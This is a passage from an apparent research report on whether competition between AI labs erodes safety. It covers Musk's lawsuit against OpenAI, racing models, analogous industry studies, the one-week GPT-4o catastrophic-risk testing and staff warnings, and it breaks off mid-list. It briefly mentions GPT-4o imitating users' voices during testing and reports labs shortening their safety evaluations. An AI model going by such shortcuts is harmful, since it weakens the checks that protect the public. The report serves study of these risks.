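Much of the sworn testimony about Altman's dismissal comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in February 2018. Musk sued OpenAI and its leaders in a California state court on February 29, 2024, and again in federal court on August 5. He accused them of breaking the company's founding agreement by putting profit ahead of AI safety. The trial in spring 2026 was about something narrower, and Musk lost because he had sued too late. A trial on the broader accusation could have been very informative, because courts, unlike reporters, can compel testimony and documents.

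### From dangerous AI to charitable money

Musk's case started from the fear of uncontrolled AI. According to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*, he claimed that AGI was so risky that the people developing it should work for a nonprofit and have no profit motive. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and said the money was for that purpose. His lawyers had earlier put the sum at about $45 million. In his view, Altman and Brockman betrayed the purpose by moving staff and intellectual property into a profit-making arm and taking $13 billion from Microsoft. His lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that the defendants "stole a charity".

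Musk's fear of AI was not enough for a legal claim, however. He had to show that OpenAI had broken a duty it owed, and in 2024 no federal law required developers to test a model before releasing it. His lawyers relied instead on the law of charitable trusts. A charitable trust arises when someone gives money for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient takes on a duty to use it for that purpose. Fortune (2025) reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, thought the whole case would depend on whether Musk and his co-founders had made such an arrangement.

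Musk's best evidence was messages from 2015. When Altman asked him for $30 million over five years, Musk answered that they had to discuss governance first, because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Some weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the donations came with no conditions and that the messages were too vague to create a trust.

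The judge refused in March 2025 to block OpenAI's conversion and considered it a toss-up whether a trust existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she still thought the evidence was unclear and left the question to a jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

Safety was part of the alleged promise, but the legal claim did not depend on how carefully OpenAI tested its models. A jury could have found that OpenAI broke the trust by enriching its president, or that no trust existed, without deciding whether the testing was adequate.

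### The claims that reached the jury

In late 2024, Musk widened the federal suit by adding Microsoft and the investor Reid Hoffman as defendants and his own AI company, xAI, as a plaintiff. In May 2025, Gonzalez Rogers removed the claims of false advertising and breach of fiduciary duty but let the fraud claim continue. That August she permanently dismissed two racketeering claims, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025).

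Dozens of claims were left. The judge chose three for an early trial because of their importance to the public:

- breach of charitable trust, against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman
- unjust enrichment, meaning that the same defendants had unfairly profited from Musk's donations
- aiding and abetting the breach of trust, against Microsoft

Musk wanted the defendants to give up as much as $134 billion. In April 2026 he asked the court to award any damages to OpenAI's charity, remove Altman from the board, and dismantle the for-profit company. The change made it harder to accuse him of suing for the money, although a victory on those terms would have badly damaged xAI's largest competitor.

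### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI argued that Musk had wanted a profit-making arm himself, as long as he controlled it. By 2017 the founders believed they needed one to raise money and attract researchers. Musk later proposed taking a majority stake or merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. The others refused, and he left. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that when the company succeeded without him, he became unhappy, started a rival and then sued to slow OpenAI down. Outside the court their lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports.

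Musk's conduct gives this account considerable support. He announced xAI in July 2023, seven months before the first suit, and built it as a business. In February 2025 he led a group of investors who offered about $97 billion for the nonprofit's assets, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that profit has no place in building AGI. He also admitted on the witness stand that xAI had "partly" trained its chatbot, Grok, on the output of OpenAI's models.

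None of this shows whether OpenAI kept its word. A competitor may have a selfish reason to expose a real breach of trust, and Musk had also donated to OpenAI.

Musk testified that he had helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit "counterpoint" to Google's profit-driven DeepMind. Both sides agreed that within two years the founders had concluded that a pure charity could not raise enough money to keep up. Five years before ChatGPT, competition had thus pushed them to change a structure they had chosen partly as a protection. This is the case's most useful evidence about racing, and good evidence that competition can weaken a safeguard, though the nonprofit kept formal control and nobody has linked the 2017 decision to a test that OpenAI later dropped.

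OpenAI countersued in April 2025. It accused Musk of a "years-long harassment campaign" (quoted in PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI’s Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed*) and of using misleading attacks in the media and a "sham bid" to make it harder for the company to raise money. According to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*, Musk replied that the US constitution protected his statements, including his warnings to the attorneys general of California and Delaware about the conversion. The judge allowed the countersuit to go ahead in August 2025, but it was not part of the 2026 trial.

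### The brief by twelve former employees

Twelve former OpenAI employees, who had less to gain, made a similar complaint in April 2025, when they asked the court to hear them as amici curiae, or outsiders who offer a court relevant information. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, filed their brief. They said OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots and warned that a company free of the nonprofit's control would have reasons to cut corners on safety. One of them called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said he had lied to staff about his part in making departing employees promise never to criticise the company.

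These twelve former employees are better witnesses than Musk to what OpenAI had told its staff. They had worked there after he left, and they were not asking for billions of dollars or Altman's removal. Their warning about safety, though, was a prediction about a plan that OpenAI soon changed. On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Musk's lawyers dismissed the new plan as a "cosmetic restructuring" and continued the suit.

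The California attorney general declined to join Musk's case that April. In October, he and Delaware's attorney general reached a settlement with OpenAI that, unlike Musk's suit, imposed specific safety obligations on the company.

### What the jury could hear about safety

The trial opened in Oakland on April 27, 2026, and the jury heard more than 20 witnesses over 11 days. Each side accused the other of caring too little about AI safety. Judge Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped them from offering evidence on the subject or arguing about it at length, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Jurors also sent in questions about AI safety, but she would not let the lawyers answer them.

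The limits mattered most for Stuart Russell, a witness for Musk's side who is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the best-known researchers on AI safety. Before his testimony, Molo asked what Russell could discuss, and the judge answered that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial. Russell therefore could not tell the jury that AGI might wipe out humanity. The judge also ruled out the word "extinction" as prejudicial, meaning that it might sway jurors for reasons unrelated to the legal claims.

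Local News Matters called the ruling one of the trial's ironies, since the founders had said they created OpenAI because they feared a catastrophe. The ruling was legally sensible because a juror who believed that OpenAI might help to end the human race could have voted to punish it for building AI, regardless of what it had promised Musk in 2015. The same argument would also have applied to Musk. With the jury out of the room, the judge remarked that he was building a for-profit company "in the exact space" that he considered so dangerous. She said a federal court might one day hear a case about AI harming humanity, but "that is not this trial".

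The court still heard some evidence about safety because it was also relevant to honesty and control. The most specific was the testimony of Murati and the former directors about Altman and OpenAI's safety checks. Molo argued in closing that after Microsoft's $10 billion deal in 2023, OpenAI gave up on safety and on publishing its technology openly, and instead "enriched investors and insiders". He had strong evidence of the enrichment. Brockman, who testified that the mission came first for him, had written in his journal about how he might make a billion dollars, and his stake is now worth about $30 billion. Altman held stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies that have since signed large contracts with OpenAI.

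These facts show that OpenAI's leaders had a motive to put profit first. To show that they acted on it at the expense of safety, Musk would have needed evidence about particular models and tests, and the judge's rulings left little room for such evidence.

The evidence about Musk's own attitude was unflattering. When a young safety researcher at OpenAI warned him at an all-hands meeting that a race to build AGI could be unsafe, Musk called him a "jackass". One insult is weak evidence of how someone would run a laboratory, but it is awkward for a plaintiff whose case rested on the need for caution. Critics of xAI have a more substantial complaint about its missing safety reports, which a later section covers.

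The trial produced much testimony about how hard AI companies compete. MLex, a news service that covers regulation, quoted the judge's conclusion, which few people had doubted, that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry".

### The verdict of May 18, 2026

On May 18, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had brought both main claims after the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing, had run out. The claim that Microsoft had aided a breach also failed, because it depended on the claim for the breach itself.

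The jury was advisory, so the judge could have decided differently. She accepted the verdict at once and dismissed the three claims, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding".

The Ringer (2026) gives the deadlines as two years for one of the main claims and three for the other. Musk filed the federal suit in August 2024, so he was too late if he knew, or should have known, of the alleged wrongs before August 2022 for the first claim or August 2021 for the second. He said that he realised what had happened only in late 2022, when he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion deal. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that the company had announced its profit-making arm and Microsoft's first investment in 2019, and that it had spent Musk's donations years before the deadline.

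The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) reproduced, shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether a charitable trust existed, whether OpenAI had broken it or whether anyone had profited unfairly. They also did not rule on OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire its staff for a rival business. The court therefore made no finding on whether OpenAI had put profit before safety. Some news reports said that the jury had cleared OpenAI, but this was true only in the sense that OpenAI no longer faced those claims.

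To find that Musk had sued too late, the jury had to look at what he knew by 2021 or 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT after both cut-off dates, so the finding has no bearing on how carefully the company tested ChatGPT or any later product.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality", which understates the rule's value a little. Deadlines stop a donor from waiting to see whether a venture becomes valuable before complaining about how it was set up, and OpenAI was worth around $852 billion by the time of the trial. But Musk was right that the jury had not ruled on the substance of his case. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a commentary from the University of Western Australia, concludes that private individuals are unreliable enforcers of a nonprofit's promises. This seems fair, since the person with the strongest motive to sue may be a competitor and may sue too late.

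### Appeals and the remaining claims

Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. His lawyer, Steven Molo, planned to ask for permission to appeal before the trial court dealt with the rest of the case, which still included OpenAI's countersuit and Musk's antitrust claims. An appeal would probably depend on when a reasonable person in Musk's position would have noticed the change at OpenAI. If Musk won the appeal, the most likely result would be another trial about the donations, and the same reasons for excluding existential risk would apply.

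In a separate case, Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets. A San Francisco judge dismissed the suit in June 2026, finding that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former engineer to steal them, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI filed a notice of appeal to the Ninth Circuit in July, MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported.

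The other is an antitrust suit in Texas, in which Musk's companies accuse Apple and OpenAI of conspiring to monopolise the AI chatbot market. Apple settled in September 2026, and a jury in Fort Worth will hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026). In this suit, Musk complains that OpenAI has left chatbot makers with too little competition.

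## Models, experiments and evidence from other industries

Researchers who build mathematical models of an AI race mostly conclude that competition makes safety worse, whereas Musk's antitrust suit in Texas relies on the usual assumption that the public gains when companies compete. The researchers use their models to work out what companies would do given certain goals and certain knowledge of one another, which helps to identify the conditions that lead to a race to the bottom. The models cannot show what any real company did, but experiments and records from other fields give some idea of whether people behave as the researchers assume.

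### The model of 2013

Later researchers still build on a model that is much older than ChatGPT. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model has five quantities:

- **n** is the number of teams.
- **c** is a team's capability, or how good it is at building AI. Chance sets it somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
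- **µ** sets how much capability matters compared with taking risks.
- **s** is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- **e** is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to a rival.

Each team's score is its capability, c, minus its level of safety precautions, s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it. When e is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

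A team gains little from recklessness when µ is large, because differences in capability are much bigger than the one point it can gain by dropping every precaution, but the most reckless team usually wins when µ is small.

Armstrong and his two colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In one case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and his colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. In this case, all n teams choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning.

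Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each victory it takes from a rival is worth s × e, the difference between s for its own win and s × (1 − e) for the rival's. The cost is an extra chance of disaster, ε, in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

s × e/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(e × n)

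If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. When µ = 1 and e = 1, half of all races between two teams end in disaster, as do 80% of races between five teams. If the two teams are only half as hostile (e = 0.5), they choose complete safety and the risk disappears.

The researchers were surprised to find that information increased the risk. For two fully hostile teams with µ = 2, the risk is zero if nobody knows anyone's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. A team that knows it is weak can hope to win only by taking risks. When capabilities are public, a team with a narrow lead has to cut precautions to stop the second team from overtaking it. The risk was always lowest when no team knew any capabilities, but public knowledge could be safer than private knowledge when enmity was low and µ was small.

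Adding teams usually increased the danger, but it could reduce it when teams knew only their own capability. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% when µ = 1, but lowers it from 2.1% to 0.5% when µ = 6.

The model assumes that precautions always slow a team down, which people dispute in the case of AI companies. If careful work also makes a product more reliable and easier to sell, subtracting s from c is wrong. The teams also choose only once, so a team cannot slow down after seeing a rival do so.

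### A worked example with two labs

In a simplified version of the model, two equally capable labs each choose a safety level of 1 (careful) or 0.8 (cutting corners). The less careful lab wins the race, and if both choose the same level, a coin toss decides. As before, winning is worth 1, a rival's success is worth 1 − e, and a disaster is worth 0.

If both labs are careful, each has an even chance of getting 1 or 1 − e, which averages 1 − e/2. If only one lab cuts corners, it is certain to win, but its AI works only 80% of the time, so its average is 0.8. A lab with a careful rival therefore does better by cutting corners when 0.8 is more than 1 − e/2, or when e is above 0.4.

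| What the labs do | Expected value at e = 0.5 | Expected value at e = 0.2 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 0.75 each | 0.90 each | 0% |
| One cuts corners | 0.80 for that lab, 0.40 for the careful one | 0.80 for that lab, 0.64 for the careful one | 20% |
| Both cut corners | 0.60 each | 0.72 each | 20% |

At e = 0.5, a lab does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does. It gets 0.80 rather than 0.75 against a careful rival, and 0.60 rather than 0.40 against a careless one. Both labs therefore cut corners and get 0.60, although both would prefer the 0.75 they would get if both were careful. This is a race to the bottom, and a promise to be careful is not credible because each lab would gain by breaking it.

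At e = 0.2, a lab does best by matching its rival, whether the rival is careful or cuts corners. It does better by being careful if it thinks there is more than a 44% chance that its rival will be careful too. Here a believable promise or an inspection could prevent the race, even though nothing has changed from the previous case except how much the labs dislike losing.

### When competition should do no harm

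Askell and colleagues expected competition to be fairly harmless where liability law, customers and regulation penalize companies for unsafe products.

If liability law made a lab pay damages of 0.3 for causing a disaster, two careful labs would stay careful at e = 0.5, because a lab that cut corners alone would get 0.74, slightly less than the 0.75 it gets when both are careful. But a lab facing a careless rival would still do better by cutting corners (0.57 against 0.40). Damages would have to exceed 2, twice the value of winning the race, to make care the better choice in every case, and few companies could pay that much.

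Customers who value safety can offset the speed advantage a lab gains by cutting corners. If they offset it fully, careless and careful labs would be equally likely to win, and cutting corners would add risk without improving a lab's chances. But few buyers can judge how safe a neural network is, and few have much reason to punish a lab for harming other people.

Regulators can forbid the 0.8 option only if they can measure how risky a system is, and a company that dislikes one country's rules may move to another. Askell and her colleagues thought that even where all three forces work, racing companies would spend less on safety than a company that was sure to be first. In their view, the three forces raise minimum safety to a level that regulators and consumers generally accept.

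They also listed five things that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety: trust, large shared gains from cooperating, large shared losses if nobody does, little to gain by cheating, and little to lose if others cheat. In the example, the loss when others cheat depends on e. A careful lab with a careless rival is worse off than if it had cut corners too, by 0.08 at e = 0.2 and by 0.20 at e = 0.5.

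A company far ahead of its rivals has less reason to trade safety for speed. A sudden leap in technology would work against safety, because one company could gain a decisive advantage before customers or courts had time to react.

### Firms that can watch each other

Real companies watch one another for years and can change course, rather than choosing only once. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". If both meant it, their companies are in the situation at e = 0.2, where each lab wants to be careful if the other is.

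*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm earns more the further it gets and less the further its rival gets, but further development also raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the risk eventually outweighs the profit from going further, both stop in time to limit the danger, because the first to stop knows that its rival will notice and have no reason to continue. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, they may race forever, and in that case disaster is certain. Learning sooner does not always help, because it also tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

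In this model, trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational rather than a "crazy type" that will never stop. With low trust, the firms always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may either race or stop at once. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

In September the same two economists published *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models firms that can slow down, pause and start again. They assume that safety knowledge advances at a steady rate and that danger arises only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge. Firms that hold back to let safety catch up are "pacing". When the risk to the firms is low, only racing is stable. When it is moderate, both racing and pacing are stable, and when it is high, only pacing is stable. Patience and faster progress in safety research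 make pacing more likely, though very fast safety progress does not by itself rule out a race.

Firms in the model race when the risk is low, but the model counts only the risk to their own profits, not harm to other people. The two harms that people fear most from AI differ in this respect. A loss of control could ruin the company that caused it, so self-interest might be enough to make companies slow down. Disinformation mostly hurts other people, so a company could spread it widely and stay profitable. On this reasoning, competition is more likely to weaken precautions against disinformation than against loss of control.

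Fudenberg and Koh also found that secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that hides its best models can build up a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it is more tempted to break an understanding. In the 2013 model, by contrast, information was dangerous, because the teams could not respond to each other and could use it only to decide when to gamble. Companies do respond to each other, as Google did when ChatGPT appeared, so the newer models are a better guide to whether AI companies should be open about what they have built.

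Another model shows why a firm might join a race it expects to end badly. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the market fragments, firms put more into speed. Above a certain market size, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate". This would explain why executives spend billions on AI while warning about it and asking for rules that bind every company.

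*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), by Bova, Di Stefano and Han, models how well tests reveal dangerous abilities in AI systems. In the model, competition can keep companies from building good tests or acting on the results. Tests may then underestimate a danger or detect it late.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Most of these models predict only the direction of an effect, such as more firms leading to more risk. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tried to estimate the size of the effects in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper models three labs from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, covering that distance at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come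 from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. It has two reasons to go faster than the three labs together would like. The first, which Gan calls the contest, is that arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. The second, which Gan calls the hazard externality, is that a catastrophe would destroy all three labs' businesses, but each lab considers only the risk it adds to its own.

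| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| The contest is removed | 0.33% | 12% |
| The hazard externality is removed | 3.1% | 33% |
| One rule sets the same share for all labs | 0.06% | 6% |

The common rule cuts the risk by 69 percentage points and lengthens the 18 months to 69 months. Removing the contest alone achieves 63 of those points, or 91% of the reduction. But if the hazard externality is removed first, removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39%. With a starting risk of 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share is 69% if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second. The order matters because the two effects multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives every reward for speed three times as much weight relative to that danger.

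The contest may therefore explain anything from a fifth to nine-tenths of the extra danger, even within one model. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and then set the strength of the contest to produce that figure, which partly builds in a large role for the contest. Gan presents the numbers as an illustrative scenario rather than estimates. If the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces the assumed race.

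Other results depend less on how Gan divides the blame. When one lab alone slows to the level of the common rule, its two rivals only reduce their research share from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues were more hopeful that one firm's commitment would slow the others, but in Gan's model rivals can speed up slightly when one lab slows down if the prize is smaller.

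Safety work also reduces the risk less than one might expect, because labs that feel safer race harder. If every lab has to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk falls only to 54%. With a common rule on speed, the same increase lowers it to 4%. Gan therefore expects that the accord AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 will not slow the race, because it provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

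### The conflict with competition policy

Several of these models imply that the public would be safer with fewer AI companies. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. A single lab would have nobody to beat and would take all the danger into account, so it would choose the same speed that the common rule sets. Armstrong and his colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge. Dziuda spoke of limiting the number of competitors and then giving those that remain enough resources for both safety and progress.

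Competition authorities normally try to prevent this kind of concentration. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) listed higher prices, restricted supply and growing inequality among its harms. If much of the economy relied on one model, its faults would affect all its users at once, and its owner could gain great influence over its own regulators. Vipra and Korinek agreed that a company with fewer rivals might give more weight to safety. They thought the market for the best models was becoming concentrated in a few companies anyway, because such models are expensive to train and cheap to run. They recommended keeping the market open to challengers and regulating the leading developers somewhat like public utilities, with both safety standards and price controls.

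The models probably overstate the benefits of a merger. Neither the 2013 model nor Gan's includes customers who leave an unsafe company for a safer one, and a merger would take away that choice. It could also remove the company that would have been the most careful.

An agreement on safety alone would do less damage, since companies could still compete on everything else. American competition law already allows some cooperation between competitors. According to Gan, the Department of Justice judges qualifying joint research and standard-setting under a "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition.

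An agreement on speed is harder to defend because customers would wait longer for better products. Gan's model has no prices or consumer demand, so it cannot show whether they would be better off overall. Each company would also still gain by secretly speeding up, which means that somebody would have to check. (A later section covers the limits that AI companies have proposed.)

In principle, open publication would avoid the conflict. If every lab immediately published its findings about capabilities, no lab could get ahead, and Gan calculates that all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule without any merger or agreement. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out. Their releases also help people with bad intentions, as Vipra and Korinek pointed out.

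### An experiment with paired players

All these models assume that people calculate their responses to rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, who played in 172 pairs.

Each player ran an imaginary company and in every round chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half steps. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did. A game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player whose company had gone furthest won a prize worth £2, and players who tied shared it.

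A winner could also suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the winner's share of Unsafe moves. For a winner who always chose Unsafe, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found practically no difference (d = −0.03, where 0.2 counts as a small effect). The 10% group, which they added later, differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, and the difference was only just statistically significant. (A figure caption in the paper reverses the direction of this difference.) Players' general taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played.

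The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the strongest was imitation. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after the opponent had done so, depending on what else the analysis took into account. Multiplying the odds by 2.4 would turn an even chance into about 70%. But the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, gave a figure of only 1.3 times, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect pairs in which both players liked taking risks.

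The evidence for the paper's title is even weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe significantly more often in only one version of the analysis, and only when both players had just chosen Safe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were somewhat more likely to choose it again. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence that falling behind makes people careless, though it provides some evidence that they copy a rival's carelessness.

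The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han also cannot show that competition itself made anyone less careful, because every player had a rival and only the risk varied. To see how much of the 56% to 64% was due to the race, they would have needed a comparison group of players who developed the same technology without a rival but with the same rewards for speed.

In the game, a setback hurt only the player who caused it, whereas an AI accident could hurt millions of people who had no part in the decision. One person spending two minutes on a choice worth a few pounds is also a poor substitute for a company board that has lawyers to advise it, regulators to answer to and a reputation to protect. Han received funding for the research from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, but the two researchers reported that their main predictions had failed.

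### Protein structures, vehicle tests and medicines

Better evidence that racing lowers quality comes from biology. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. The archive also records objective measures of each structure's quality, so researchers can compare rushed work with unhurried work.

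In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) found that the protein structures with the most scientific potential attracted more competition, took less time to finish and were of lower quality. Scientists who keep improving a structure risk being beaten to publication, and they rush the most valuable structures most because that risk is greatest when everyone wants the same one. Hill and Stein estimated that improving the low-quality structures added since the Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

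The study also allowed a comparison close to the one the experiment lacked, because some scientists hold jobs in which publishing first matters less. The link between a protein's potential and low quality was weaker in their structures. If promising proteins were simply harder to get right, these scientists should have had the same trouble, so competition is a likely cause of the lower quality.

A poor protein structure is not a dangerous product, and another team can improve it later. The incentives are similar, though. An AI company that spends another month on tests also risks being beaten to a launch, and it probably feels the pressure most with its most important models, which are the ones that need the most testing. (A later section covers how long AI companies have actually spent on tests.)

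Competition can also lower standards when nobody is racing to be first. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. The tests are meant to catch cars that pollute, but the drivers want their cars to pass. Facilities with more competitors passed a larger share of vehicles and were more likely to lose the customers whose vehicles they failed. The extra leniency was illegal and harmed people outside the transaction.

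The study shows an association, and busy areas with many garages may differ from others in ways that affect the results. But the mechanism is plausible and directly relevant to proposals for independent audits of AI. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, and can switch after a bad report, auditors competing for their business could become lenient. Bennett and colleagues argued that the problem is worst where firms cannot compete freely on price, because leniency is then one of the few things they can offer. A public body that assigned the auditors would remove most of the incentive to be lenient.

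The main example against this concern is the drug industry, where companies do not usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and her colleagues credited regulation, liability and market pressure. They compared whole industries without measuring how safety changed as competition grew, and they allowed that other factors might explain the difference. They also noted that people had raised similar worries about nanotechnology in food, another new technology.

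Their explanation fits the two studies fairly well. Quality suffered in biology, where the reward went to whoever published first, and in vehicle testing, where the customer benefited from a bad test. In both cases, competition did harm because the people who cut corners benefited and most of the consequences fell on others. A drug company has to satisfy a regulator before it can sell a new medicine, however close its rivals are, whereas AI developers in the United States still largely decide for themselves when they have tested a model enough.

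## Shortened tests, missing reports and staff warnings

AI developers mostly decide for themselves how long to test a model, so outsiders usually learn of a rushed test only when an employee talks about it. Since 2024, employees and reporters have described several such cases, most at OpenAI.

### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4 that can hold spoken conversations, on May 13, 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Three people familiar with the tests told The Washington Post that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that some of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet it. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party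 before the testing began, and the testers did the evaluations in a single week.

A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team agreed that the tests had taken one week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. The team had rehearsed beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities for hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it had also agreed with Mira Murati and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and would allow more time in future.

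OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) supports part of this defence. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked on successive versions of the model from early March to late June. During testing, the model occasionally imitated the user's voice, and OpenAI added a program that detects and blocks unapproved voices. The company had held back some multimedia features at launch to continue this kind of work, so the single week covered only part of OpenAI's checks on the model, the tests for catastrophic risks.

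The fallback plan was sensible, but it meant that the launch would go ahead on time whatever the tests found, and the results could only affect which version people got. The preparedness team also warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that the group would have little time to analyse them.

OpenAI admitted that the launch date squeezed its safety tests. There is much weaker evidence that a competitor was responsible. Google opened its annual developer conference the day after the launch, but none of the people quoted by the Post said that OpenAI was hurrying to launch before it.

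### Leike's resignation and the right to warn

Jan Leike resigned within days of the launch. He and Ilya Sutskever had led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI created in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Windows Central reported that Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders over safety. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, an engineer who had left in February, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

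When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that the team never received close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI broke up the team after ten months and moved its remaining members to other groups.

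This is better evidence of neglect than a general complaint about culture, because the promise included a number. The promise was still vague, since OpenAI had not said how much of the computing power it would provide in the first year. The link with competition is plausible but indirect. Chips used by a safety team can't also serve ChatGPT's customers or train the next model, and OpenAI needed to do both to stay ahead. But Leike blamed products in general and named no rival.

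In June 2024, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to share it. They asked the companies for four things:

- to stop making staff promise not to criticise them
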